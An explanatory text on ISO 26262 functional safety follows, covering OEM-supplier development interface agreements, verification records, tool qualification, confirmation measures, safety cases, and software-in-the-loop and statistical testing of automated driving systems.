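Suppose a carmaker buys the brake control unit of the motorway system from a supplier. The supplier tests on a HIL rig whether the unit cancels a false braking request within 300 milliseconds, and the unit does so in 250. The carmaker, or OEM (original equipment manufacturer), is responsible for the whole vehicle and wants to use this result in its safety case. But its engineers did not run the test, do not own the rig and may never see the source code. They have to rely on work products, which are the documents and other results that ISO 26262 requires as evidence that a company has carried out an activity.

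### The development interface agreement

Under Clause 5 of Part 8, a customer and a supplier who share development work comply with the standard jointly. They divide the work in a development interface agreement (DIA). The clause applies at every level of the supply chain, so a brake supplier needs a similar agreement with any firm that writes safety-related software for it.

The OEM first has to evaluate whether the supplier can develop products of comparable complexity and ASIL. Under the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the OEM must also send candidate suppliers a formal request to comply with the standard, a description of the product, and the safety goals or requirements they are to quote on. If the ASIL is still unknown, the companies assume a conservative one.

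The same edition lists seven points for the agreement itself:

| Point to settle | Illustration for the brake unit |
|---|---|
| Safety managers | One named person at each company |
| Joint tailoring of the safety lifecycle | Which steps the companies can shorten because the valves come from an earlier model |
| Activities and processes of each company | The OEM analyses hazards; the supplier writes and tests the brake software |
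| Information and work products to exchange | The supplier sends its HIL test report, including failed runs |
| People or parties responsible for each activity | A test manager at the supplier, a reviewer at the OEM |
| Target values for hardware faults | The share of dangerous faults that the unit's safety mechanisms have to cover |
| Supporting processes and tools | A common format for requirements, so that links between them survive the transfer |

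A company that drafts a DIA today should take the wording from the 2018 edition, which keeps the DIA and includes an example in Annex B. The third edition will probably keep the DIA too. The scope ISO published with the draft of Part 8 lists the same twelve supporting processes as the 2018 edition, including distributed development, verification and confidence in software tools. DIN lists the new Part 2, on safety management, under its old title. Scopes and titles only name the topics, so the detailed requirements may still change.

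### Who holds which document

ISO 26262 has no fixed method for splitting technical responsibility. Gerstmayr (2014), in *DIA und die Schnittstelle zwischen OEM und Lieferant*, describes four ways to do it: by parts list, by function, by phase of the safety lifecycle or by step in the company's development process. Splitting by parts list suits a purchasing department but works badly for a time limit that spans several parts. If the radar supplier and the brake supplier each allow themselves 200 milliseconds, both can pass their own tests while the car exceeds its 300-millisecond limit. One party has to be responsible for the total response time, and in this example that should be the OEM.

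*Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes an approach from Ford, using the example of a driver assistance system whose sensors, brakes and engine control come from several suppliers. For each document, the OEM and the supplier agree on who is responsible, when it is due, whether the other side gets a full or a short version, and how closely the other side reviews it. They also agree on whether the supplier hands the document over or only shows it on its own premises.

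For the braking test, the result might look like this:

| Work product | Author | What the other company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety goals | OEM | The goals and ASILs that concern the brakes |
| Technical safety requirements | OEM | Full copy |
| Software requirements and architecture | Supplier | Inspection on site, with spot checks |
| Source code | Supplier | Inspection on site, if at all |
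| HIL test specification and report | Supplier | Full copy |
| Evaluation of the rig's software tools | Supplier | Summary; full version on site |
| Simulation model of the brake unit | Supplier | Compiled copy that the OEM can run but not read |
| Safety validation report | OEM | Extract on the brakes |

On-site inspection lets a supplier protect its know-how, but the OEM's safety case then depends on documents the OEM does not have. The OEM should at least record which version was inspected, when, by whom and how much of it the inspector read. An inspection of version 3 of the software architecture provides little evidence about a car sold with version 5.

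Frese and colleagues recommend that the agreement also list the documents that the OEM and supplier will not exchange, which is sensible because a complete list makes gaps easier to see. For the review, they suggest that the OEM compare every technical safety requirement it has issued with the supplier's version, and only spot-check the detailed software and hardware requirements at lower levels. They report that pilot projects in chassis electronics and driver assistance applied the process successfully, but give no figures for errors found or time saved.

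The supplier also has to send information back to the OEM. In the example DIA from the 2011 edition, which Gerstmayr reproduces in part, the customer sends the technical safety concept and the hardware-software interface. The supplier answers with questions, technical limitations, change requests and updated models of how its component behaves, including how it fails. The OEM may well build these models into its simulated car. If the supplier then changes its software but not the model, the OEM goes on testing an outdated version of the brake unit. The agreement should therefore require a version number for the model that is tied to the software version.

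The 2011 text also requires the supplier to report every anomaly that occurs during its own or its subcontractors' development. A supplier that reruns a failed test until it passes, and sends only the last report, breaks this rule. The OEM and the supplier must tell each other about any change that could affect safety. They must also agree on who carries out safety validation, which will normally be the OEM because validation needs the complete vehicle.

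### Parts developed before the customer is known

A chip maker cannot sign a DIA with every carmaker that might use its chip. ISO 26262 allows it to develop a **safety element out of context (SEooC)**, a part designed for assumed requirements in an assumed vehicle. Semiconductor Engineering explains that developers of circuit blocks for driver-assistance chips do not fully know the final application at delivery. Operating systems and software libraries are other common examples. The 2018 edition exempts such off-the-shelf elements from its customer-supplier rules unless they were built to order for specific safety requirements.

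In return, the companies that use the element have to validate its assumptions in the target application. Suppose the supplier sells a standard brake unit and lists four assumptions in its safety manual:

| Assumption about the car | How the OEM could check it | Result for the motorway system |
|---|---|---|
| A braking message arrives at least every 20 milliseconds | Record the network traffic in the real car under heavy load | Holds |
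| Each message carries a checksum | Review the network specification and inject corrupted messages | Holds |
| The supply voltage stays above 9 volts | Measure it during a cold start and with all consumers switched on | Holds |
| If the unit fails, an attentive driver brakes within a second | Compare it with the item definition | **Fails**, because the driver may be looking at something else |

The last assumption was reasonable for a driver assistance system. For the motorway system, the OEM has to add a second means of braking, have the supplier change the unit, or choose another product. The supplier's test results can't resolve this mismatch, because the unit may work exactly as its manual describes.

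A HIL rig is also a poor place to check the first assumption, that messages arrive on time. It can show how the unit reacts to a late message, but the rig generates the messages itself, so their timing there is not evidence of their timing in the car.

Carmakers and suppliers can avoid forgetting an assumption by treating it like any other requirement. In the *Concept Description* of Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source automotive software project, the requirements always include the assumptions of use, and the tests link to them.

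### Plan, specification and report

Clause 9 of Part 8 asks for three work products for verification, and they apply to simulated tests as well.

The team first writes a **verification plan** that lists what it will verify and the methods, environment and tools it will use. The plan also includes the pass and fail criteria, the response to anomalies, and the rule for repeating tests after a change. The team should set the criteria before testing because an engineer who has already seen a result of 310 milliseconds may find reasons to accept a limit of 320.

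In the **verification specification**, the team describes each test case in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Each description includes a unique identifier, the version of the product under test, the starting conditions, the inputs with their timing, and the expected behaviour with its tolerances.

The **verification report**, written after the test, identifies what the team tested, refers to the plan and the specification, and records the calibration and the configuration of the test environment. A calibration is a set of adjustable values, such as thresholds, that engineers tune for each car without changing the program. The report also describes how well the results matched the expectations, and gives a clear verdict and the reasons for any failed test or skipped step.

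The report need not contain the raw data. Siemens advises engineers with large sets of automated tests to summarise the results and refer to the tool's output, giving the date, the engineer's name and the storage location. That output has to be under version control like any other work product, because a link to a folder is worthless if somebody later overwrites the contents.

### Traceability

Every test case must also trace back to a safety requirement. In the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, each safety requirement has a permanent identifier, an ASIL inherited from the requirement above it, and a place in the architecture. It must also be atomic, meaning that it cannot be divided further at that level. "The unit shall cancel the request within 300 milliseconds and warn the driver" breaks this rule because a unit that cancels in time but gives no warning would only half pass the test, which is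 not a useful result for later readers.

For the braking test the chain has five links:

1. **Safety goal SG-1:** The system shall not brake hard without cause (ASIL D).
2. **Functional safety requirement FSR-07:** The system shall brake hard only if two independent sensing channels agree.
3. **Technical safety requirement TSR-042:** The brake control unit shall cancel a request for hard braking within 300 milliseconds if only one channel supports it.
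4. **Software requirement SWR-118 (supplier):** The comparison routine shall reject such a request within 100 milliseconds of receiving it.
5. **Test case TC-311:** The radar channel alone requests full braking at 130 km/h.

TC-311 tests the third link directly. The supplier would test the software requirement separately, with a tighter limit, because the rest of the unit needs part of the 300 milliseconds.

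Engineers can follow the chain down from the requirements to find any that have no test, or to find the tests they need to repeat after changing a requirement. When a test fails, they can follow the chain up to see which safety goal is in doubt. Eclipse S-CORE links its tests at different levels in a similar way. Tests of a single feature link to that feature's requirements and architecture, and tests of the whole platform link to the top-level stakeholder requirements. The platform tests run on reference hardware, according to Eclipse S-CORE's *Verification Work Products*. The project's engineers check process and other non-functional requirements by analysis.

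Software can count the links between requirements and tests, but a person has to judge whether the tests are adequate. The tool will show TSR-042 as green after a single run on a dry, straight road, even if the unit would fail in a bend.

### A filled-in record

The following record shows what the supplier might send to the OEM. All names and values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record, date | VR-0417, 12 November 2026 |
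| Plan and specification | VP-BRK-03, version 2.1; VS-BRK-11, version 1.4 |
| Test case and requirement | TC-311, for TSR-042 version 3 (ASIL D), from FSR-07 and SG-1 |
| Product under test | Brake control unit, hardware sample C2, serial number 0093 |
| Software and calibration | Release 4.2.1; calibration set 17 |
| Test environment | HIL rig 3, configuration 28; simulator 7.2; vehicle model 5.1; last rig check on 9 November |
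| Starting conditions | 130 km/h, straight dry road, another car 25 metres behind |
| Input | The radar channel requests full braking for 2 seconds; the camera channel reports a clear road |
| Pass criterion | In every run, the unit withdraws its brake-pressure command within 300 milliseconds of the request |
| Result | 200 runs with varied message timing; longest time 250 milliseconds |
| Verdict | **Passed** |
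| Steps not run | Low supply voltage, because the rig's power supply was defective; rescheduled as TC-311b |
| Anomalies | In run 146 the log lacks 40 milliseconds of data; ticket 2208, cause found, run repeated |
| Raw data | Test archive, folder VR-0417, write-protected |
| Tester and reviewer | Two named engineers |

The result holds only for release 4.2.1 with calibration set 17, in the recorded test environment. If the OEM later asks for a firmer pedal feel and the supplier changes the calibration, an engineer has to analyse whether the change could affect the timing before anyone relies on the old result. The low-voltage step was also skipped. A low supply voltage could slow the unit down or restart it, so TSR-042 is only partly verified, even though the result is marked "passed".

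Some projects need only a shorter record for each test case. Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Verification Report*, a public template for software up to ASIL B, uses tool-generated lists to show which test case covers which requirement and whether it passed, failed or did not run. This format is better for hundreds of automated tests, as long as the whole batch uses the same versions and environment, and these are listed once at the top.

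### How far to trust the software tool

The record names a simulator and a vehicle model but gives no evidence that either can be trusted. Clause 11 of Part 8 covers the simulator, along with compilers, code generators and every other software tool that safety work relies on. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues explain in their paper *ISO 26262* that a tool error can put a fault into the product or leave an existing one undetected. A simulator mainly poses the second risk, but it also poses the first if engineers use it to choose the brake thresholds.

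The evaluation goes as follows.

1. **Describe the use.** The team records the tool's version and configuration, what the engineers use it for, the computer environment, and the highest ASIL that depends on it. Validas, a firm that specialises in tool qualification, also lists the user manual and a description of how the tool behaves under abnormal conditions among the documents to have ready.
2. **Rate the tool impact (TI).** The rating is TI1 if the team can argue that no malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or hide one. In all other cases it is TI2.
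3. **Rate the tool error detection (TD).** This is the confidence that the team would prevent or detect a malfunction of the tool. As Siemens summarises the definitions, TD2 stands for medium confidence and TD3 for all remaining cases. TD1 stands for high confidence.
4. **Read off the tool confidence level (TCL)** from the table below.
5. **Qualify the tool** if the level is TCL2 or TCL3. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

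| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The rating depends largely on the surrounding process, so even an unreliable tool can reach TCL1 if engineers check all its output by other means. Without any checks, an excellent tool can be rated TCL3. Whenever a work product of the safety lifecycle relies on a software tool, the tool must be evaluated, but it does not always need to be qualified. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) is too strict in describing qualification as necessary in every such case.

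The standard offers four qualification methods, with these marks for ASIL A, B, C and D:

| Method | TCL2 | TCL3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1a Increased confidence from use | ++ ++ ++ + | ++ ++ + + |
| 1b Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ ++ ++ + | ++ ++ + + |
| 1c Validation of the tool | + + + ++ | + + ++ ++ |
| 1d Development of the tool under a safety standard | + + + ++ | + + ++ ++ |

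For method 1a, the team needs records showing that the tool has worked in comparable projects, in the same version and for a similar purpose. For method 1c, it tests the tool against the tool's own requirements. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* used this method for an existing program that checks designs for violations of their requirements. The concern was that the program might overlook a violation, so the team validated it with a set of test cases. A team could test a simulator the same way by loading brake software deliberately written to take 400 milliseconds to cancel a request and checking whether the simulator reports a failure.

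### One simulator, two ratings

In the first use, the supplier's programmers run 500 braking scenarios on the simulator every night to catch mistakes early. Before each release, other engineers repeat all 500 on the HIL rig with different simulation software, and repeat a sample on a test track. A simulator error could hide a fault in the brake software, so the tool impact is TI2. The later tests would very probably reveal that fault, so the error detection is TD1. TI2 and TD1 together give TCL1, which means the supplier can use the simulator without qualifying it.

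In the second use, the OEM injects sensor faults in 40,000 combinations of speed, traffic and fault timing. Nobody will repeat these runs in another environment, and the passes go directly into the safety case. The tool impact is again TI2, but a simulator error that turns a failure into a pass would go undetected, so the simulator is rated TD3 and therefore TCL3. For an ASIL D safety goal, the standard's preferred methods are then to validate the tool or to use one developed under a safety standard.

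The TD1 rating in the first use is hard to defend if the HIL rig uses the same vehicle model as the simulator, because an error in that model affects both and the second test repeats the mistake. It is also hard to defend if the team repeats only the failed scenarios, because this reveals false alarms but misses the dangerous errors, which are among the passes. In either case, TD3 may be the correct rating.

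The OEM may also be able to argue for a better rating, TD2, in the second use if it repeats a random sample of the 40,000 passes on an independent rig. The argument will be weak for simulator errors that affect only a handful of runs, since the sample would probably miss them.

### What a vendor's certificate covers

Tool vendors sell certificates and qualification kits to shorten this work. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), such a kit may contain descriptions of the tool's functions, its requirements, a list of error messages and test reports. The paper also stresses that the tool's user keeps full responsibility and that a qualification holds only for a specific application. Accordingly, the clause on predetermined confidence levels in Part 8 requires a company that adopts somebody else's rating to check first that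 it is valid for its own use.

A certificate may also cover less than a buyer expects. dSPACE advertises that the testing organisation TÜV SÜD has certified its AutomationDesk software for testing safety-related systems. AutomationDesk starts HIL test runs and collects the results, so the certificate covers that software but not the customer's finished rig. dSPACE tells customers to verify the whole HIL system after assembly and repeatedly while it is in use.

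Even a certificate for the simulator would leave out the question that matters most for automated driving, which is whether the simulated car and road behave like real ones. Take an emergency stop from 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) on a wet road. The simulator computes the braking distance as

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. An engineer sets μ to 0.8 and gets 83 metres. If the real wet road offers only 0.5, the car needs 133 metres. The program has calculated correctly, and any qualification test would confirm the 83 metres as the right answer for the given input. But the car would hit a lorry that it misses in the simulation.

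ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* treats model validation, the check of a model against reality, as a separate requirement from tool qualification, in which a company specifies how it will use a tool and shows that the tool complies. Validas' *Digital Twin Qualification* likewise covers how to gain confidence in both the model and the simulator, and it distinguishes between the software, tools and libraries in the simulation.

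The vendor cannot validate the model in advance because it does not know the customer's car, tyres or radar. Validating each part separately is not enough either. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing of automated driving* (2021) distinguishes the quality of single models from that of coupled ones. A tyre model and a brake model may each match their own measurements but give the wrong braking distance when coupled, for example because one passes its values on too late.

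A team can bring the two demands closer together by including accuracy in the description of the tool's use. Instead of "computes braking distances", the entry could read "predicts the braking distance of this car on wet asphalt to within 5 per cent". Validating the tool for that use then requires measurements on a wet track. ISO 26262 does not spell out this approach, but Clause 11 does not prevent it, and some regulators now ask for a file with much the same evidence.

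### Reviews, audit and assessment

The engineers who wrote the test record also believe in their product, so the standard requires other people to examine the work. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) calls these examinations confirmation measures, and their purpose is to judge the functional safety that the item has achieved or an element's contribution to it. There are three kinds:

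- In a **confirmation review**, the reviewer checks whether an important work product, such as the hazard analysis or the test strategy, meets the requirements of ISO 26262.
- In a **functional safety audit**, the auditor checks whether the company has followed the required processes.
- In a **functional safety assessment**, the assessor judges whether the item achieves functional safety.

For record VR-0417, a confirmation reviewer might ask why the test strategy relies on a rig for the timing requirement. An auditor would follow ticket 2208 to see whether anyone investigated the missing data. An assessor would consider the record with the rest of the evidence and would probably point out that nobody has run the low-voltage test yet.

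Part 2 grades how far these people must stand apart from the authors:

- **I0:** The measure is only a recommendation, but if the company carries it out, a person other than the author has to do it.
- **I1:** A different person must do it.
- **I2:** The person must come from another team and report to a different direct superior.
- **I3:** The person must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

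| Confirmation measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the integration and test strategy | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Functional safety audit | none | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | none | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The hazard analysis always requires the strictest grade of independent review. If a department could approve its own analysis, it could lower its own ASIL, which would also reduce the independence required of the people who check its later work.

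Even I3 does not require assessors from an outside company. A large OEM can employ its own assessors in a separate department, and they may know the product better than outsiders would. But they work for the same company as the people who want to start production on time, which puts them under pressure. The standard's rules on management and resources limit this pressure but cannot remove it.

The 2011 edition requires an assessment at the supplier's premises for ASIL C and D and recommends one for ASIL B. The OEM or someone it names carries out the assessment, and a note allows the OEM to name the supplier itself. For ASIL D, the OEM may also audit the supplier at any appropriate time. The 2018 edition changed the heading from assessment "at supplier's premises" to assessment activities "in a distributed development", so the 2011 rules on location may no longer apply as written.

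Frese and colleagues advise assessors to concentrate on technical documents for the function in question rather than rely only on process descriptions and presentations. This advice is especially useful for simulated tests, because the configuration entries in two test records will show whether the HIL rig and the nightly simulator share a vehicle model, while a slide about the supplier's simulation process will not. In Frese and colleagues' process, the assessment team recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

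### How the results enter the safety case

Under ISO 26262, the safety case must contain an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows the product satisfies them. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* describes this as the desired result of applying the standard. Passed tests are not enough on their own, because the safety case must also explain why the tests, taken together, support the claim.

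For the claim that a false alarm from the radar will not lead to dangerous braking, record VR-0417 supplies one piece of evidence out of several:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The unit cancels a false request within 300 milliseconds | VR-0417, plus the missing low-voltage test | Supplier |
| Braking for 300 milliseconds does not endanger the driver behind | Safety validation in the vehicle | OEM |
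| The messages on the rig resemble those in the car | Comparison with recorded network traffic | OEM and supplier |
| The test tools would have revealed a failure | Tool evaluation and, where necessary, qualification report | Supplier |
| The car meets the assumptions behind the off-the-shelf parts | Checks against the safety manuals | OEM and supplier |

The supplier writes a safety case for the brake unit, and the OEM builds on it in the safety case for the whole item. In the DIA, the two companies have to agree on the documents that each needs from the other. The comparison in the third row deserves particular attention because the supplier has the rig and the OEM has the car. Unless the DIA assigns the comparison to one of them, each may assume that the other has made it.

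Finally, the OEM decides whether to approve the release for production, taking into account the results of the confirmation measures. If the assessor has accepted the brake unit on condition that the supplier completes TC-311b, the OEM cannot treat that condition as met until the rig's power supply has been repaired and the test has been run.

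## Software-in-the-loop tests: how they work and what they can show

The supplier's 500 nightly braking scenarios and the OEM's 40,000 combinations of sensor faults are typical uses of software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing. Neither needs a control unit or a test rig, so a company can run as many tests at once as it has computers. How much a passed test shows depends on the models used in the run.

### One closed-loop run, step by step

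Suppose the motorway system is driving at 130 km/h when a car doing 100 km/h pulls into its lane 30 metres ahead. A SIL test of this cut-in goes as follows:

1. **Load the scenario.** The scenario file gives the starting positions and speeds and the moment at which the other car changes lanes. A road file gives the lanes, bends and slopes.
2. **Move the traffic.** A traffic model works out what each of the other drivers does next.
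3. **Simulate the sensors.** A sensor model converts the positions of the surrounding vehicles into the data that the radar and the camera would deliver.
4. **Run the driving software.** In the usual design, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe, perception software finds the objects in the sensor data, planning software chooses a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking commands.
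5. **Move the car.** A vehicle dynamics model calculates how the brakes, tyres and body respond.
6. **Advance the clock**, for example by 10 milliseconds, and return to step 2. A 30-second run takes 3,000 rounds.
7. **Check the result.** A test manager, which is another program, compares the log with the pass criteria.

The cut-in test needs at least two pass criteria. The cars must not touch, and the system must not brake much harder than necessary, because another vehicle may be close behind. If the system starts to brake after half a second, a deceleration of about 1.3 m/s² is enough to avoid contact. A system that brakes at 8 m/s² should therefore fail the test, even though it avoids the collision.

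Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, use a catalogue of 13 scenarios, each lasting 30 to 60 seconds, with criteria of this kind: a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front, limits on acceleration, no collisions, and arrival at the destination. Their catalogue tests a simulated driver, and their paper shows how simple such a driver can be. The gap it wants to keep is

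s* = s₀ + vT + v(v − v_front) / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap at standstill, v its own speed, T the desired time gap, v_front the speed of the vehicle ahead, and a and b set how briskly it accelerates and brakes. The smaller the real gap is compared with s*, the harder the simulated driver brakes.

In one of their tests, this driver settled at a time gap of two seconds, which is 72 metres at 130 km/h. In the supplier's test TC-311, the car behind was 25 metres away, a gap of 0.7 seconds. A simulated follower that keeps 72 metres and is never distracted would make needless braking look harmless, so the OEM has to choose the time gap T, and probably a reaction delay, with the safety goal in mind.

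*Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete loop built from existing programs. A tool based on a language model finds a described situation, such as a cut-in, in recordings of real traffic and writes it to a scenario file. The simulator CarMaker then moves the vehicles and sends their positions to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulated sensor reports each object's true position, speed, size and type, so the runs tested Apollo's planning and control but could not show whether it would have detected the objects from camera images.

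### Replaying a recorded drive

Engineers could also have played the recording to Apollo in an open loop. The cut-in simulated by Bi and colleagues shows how a closed loop differs. The other car was 7 metres away in the recording, but about 36 metres away in the simulation when the manoeuvre began. Bi and colleagues explain that Apollo detected the car and slowed down. Since the gap was already that large when the lane change began, Apollo must have been driving differently from the recorded human before then.

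A replay would have shown Apollo a car at 7 metres however Apollo drove, so replays suit tests of perception better than tests of driving. In a closed loop, however, a cautious system can avoid the dangerous situation that the engineers wanted to test. If they need the cut-in to happen at 7 metres, they have to trigger the lane change at a set gap rather than a set time, which scenario files allow.

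Some teams mix the two and let the tested car move freely among vehicles that follow their recorded paths. This works until the tested car brakes and the recorded car behind it, which does not react, drives into it. Somebody then has to sort these false crashes from the real ones.

### Virtual control units

In a simple SIL test, engineers compile only the driving function and let the simulator supply its inputs. Other tests use a virtual ECU, a program that contains more of the control unit's software and runs on an ordinary computer. It interacts with the rest of the simulation as the real control unit would, down to the network messages it sends.

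Virtual ECUs differ in how complete they are. The least complete contain the application, here the braking function, and simple stand-ins for everything beneath it. More complete ones also include the production version of the basic software (the operating system, drivers and communication functions that connect an application to its hardware). They can reveal faults that a test of the function alone would miss, such as a braking request that sits in the wrong part of a message or that the program discards because of a bad checksum.

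All of these still use code compiled for a PC, so they would not reveal that the squared speed overflows a 16-bit integer on the small controller. To catch the overflow before the hardware exists, engineers can run the program compiled for the target on an emulator, which imitates the target's processor instruction by instruction. Emulators are slow, and most imitate the results of the instructions but not their exact timing, so engineers need the real unit to test timing.

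Software-in-the-loop tests appeal to OEMs mainly because testing can start early. A supplier can deliver a virtual ECU months before the first hardware sample, and the OEM can connect it to other suppliers' virtual ECUs to look for misunderstandings between the suppliers.

### Joining models from different companies

The brake model may come from the supplier, the radar model from another company and the traffic from a university. Four standards cover most of what they need to exchange:

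| Standard | What it describes | In the cut-in test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSCENARIO | The course of events | The other car changes lanes when the gap is 30 metres |
| OpenDRIVE | The road | Three lanes and a gentle bend |
| Open Simulation Interface (OSI) | Messages about the surroundings | Positions and speeds of all vehicles, either true or as a sensor would report them |
| Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) | The packaging of a model, with its inputs and outputs | The supplier's compiled brake model |

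FMI lets a supplier deliver a model that the OEM can run but not read. FMI passes single numbers, such as a brake pressure, while an OSI message is a structured list that may describe fifty vehicles. A common solution is to leave the list in memory and pass only its address through FMI.

Geller and colleagues packaged their simulated driver in this way and ran it unchanged in three simulators, OpenPASS, CARLA and CarMaker. It behaved similarly in all three, but they warn that the simulators' time steps and vehicle dynamics can alter the exact results. The standards make sure that the parts fit together, which is little evidence that the assembled simulation is correct.

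Errors can arise where the parts of a simulation connect. CarMaker's vehicle axes point forward, left and up, while Apollo's point right, forward and up. Bi and colleagues had to convert between them, because otherwise the car's heading would have been wrong by 90 degrees. An error that large is obvious in the first run, but a delay is harder to spot. If two models exchange data every 100 milliseconds and the brake command arrives one exchange late, a car at 130 km/h travels an extra 3.6 metres before braking. Nothing on the screen would look odd, but the extra distance could decide whether a close run passes.

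### Simulation while the safety concept is still on paper

SIL tests usually belong to the right side of the V, but simulation can also help on the left, while engineers are still writing the functional safety concept. The example concept requires two independent sensing channels to agree before the car brakes hard. The OEM would like to reuse a camera from an older emergency braking system as one of these channels, and simulation can help engineers check whether the camera's range is long enough.

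A car travelling at 130 km/h on a wet road needs 133 metres to stop for a stationary lorry, plus another 18 metres if the channels take half a second to agree. Simple arithmetic is therefore enough to show that a camera that recognises vehicles only up to 120 metres away is inadequate. Arithmetic is less useful when the road bends, a van hides the lorry until the last moment, or the radar's field of view only partly overlaps the camera's.

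In *AD-EYE*, Mohan and Törngren (2019) describe a platform they developed for such questions at the Swedish university KTH. Engineers first write the operational design domain as a set of scenarios, kept separate from the driving software so that every team works with the same set. They then automatically vary the number and position of the sensors, the speeds and the light. They can also inject faults such as dead camera pixels.

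In the paper's case study, two channels could control the car. The nominal channel ran Autoware, an open-source driving program, and received simulated sensor data degraded by hidden objects, weather and low light. The safety channel had the simpler task of stopping the car as safely as possible, and could always override the nominal channel. It received the true positions of all objects directly from the simulator.

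With this set-up, Mohan and Törngren tested and refined some functional requirements and confirmed some assumptions about the field of view certain sensors needed. They call the results preliminary, and they had not worked through all the requirements. The middleware that connected the programs could not reproduce an embedded computer's scheduling or real-time behaviour. They still considered tests in the vehicle necessary.

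Because the safety channel has perfect knowledge, it gives engineers a reliable reference for when the car should have stopped, which they can use to judge the nominal channel. It does not show that a safety channel with real sensors would stop the car in time. A team that used this result directly in its safety concept would be assuming what it has to prove. For comparing two sensor layouts, though, the platform only has to rank them correctly.

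### From one sentence to a million runs

The German research project PEGASUS sorted scenarios into three levels, which are now in common use:

| Level | Form | Cut-in example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A slower car pulls in ahead of the system on a motorway |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Own speed 80–130 km/h; other car's speed 60–120 km/h; gap 5–60 metres |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 130 km/h; 100 km/h; 30 metres |

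Safety experts can discuss the functional scenario in the hazard analysis, but a simulator can run only concrete scenarios. The first difficulty is that one logical scenario contains many concrete ones. Adding the duration of the lane change, the road's friction and the distance of the car behind brings the number of parameters to six. With ten values for each, there are one million combinations. At 30 seconds per run, they take about 347 days on one machine or 8.3 hours on a thousand.

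A large carmaker can afford a thousand machines, so six parameters are manageable. A seventh raises the time to almost three and a half days and an eighth to about five weeks, for one type of cut-in and one software version. Even then, the grid can miss failures that occur between the values it tests. If the system fails only at gaps between 12 and 14 metres, and the grid tests 11 and 17, every run passes.

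A grid also gives all its points equal weight. If 2 per cent of a million runs end in a crash, the engineers still do not know the crash rate on the road, because the grid contains as many cut-ins at 5 metres as at 60. To calculate that rate, they need to know how often each situation occurs in real traffic.

### Why driving alone cannot prove a low fatality rate

One could avoid all this by driving on real roads, where situations occur at their natural frequency. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far the cars would have to go. Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than F, a fleet has to drive so far that a run without deaths would have had at most a 5 per cent chance at that rate:

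(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

For small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is −3.0. The result is the earlier SOTIF formula for test time, counted in miles:

n ≈ 3 / F

In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died in traffic per 100 million miles driven. Automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality (3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

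This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock find that measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only bounding it, would require a fleet to record 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. The hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far.

At least one fleet has since come close to the lowest of these figures, 275 million miles. The robotaxi operator Waymo counts more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. But 275 million miles are enough only if they include no deaths, and the benchmark covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas. Waymo's software also changed over those miles. Finally, Waymo collected the miles in service, whereas a carmaker needs its evidence before it can sell a new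 motorway system, which was Kalra and Paddock's point.

Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but estimating a crash rate still takes too many of them if the simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic. In one experiment described below, a usable estimate would have required 190 million drives of 400 metres. At 12 seconds each, they would take 72 years on one machine running in real time.

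### Counting rare crashes with fewer runs

Importance sampling is a way to simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. If n runs with conditions x₁ to xₙ are drawn from the test's own distribution q, the crash rate in natural traffic is approximately

p ≈ (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of the conditions in natural traffic, and q is their probability in the test.

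If 1 cut-in in 10,000 is abrupt, and the motorway system crashes in 2 per cent of the abrupt ones and in none of the others, the true rate is 2 crashes per million cut-ins. With natural traffic, an engineer needs 50 million runs to see about 100 crashes. If half of the simulated cut-ins are abrupt, 10,000 runs include about 5,000 abrupt cut-ins, and about 100 of these end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, again 2 per million, from one five-thousandth of the runs.

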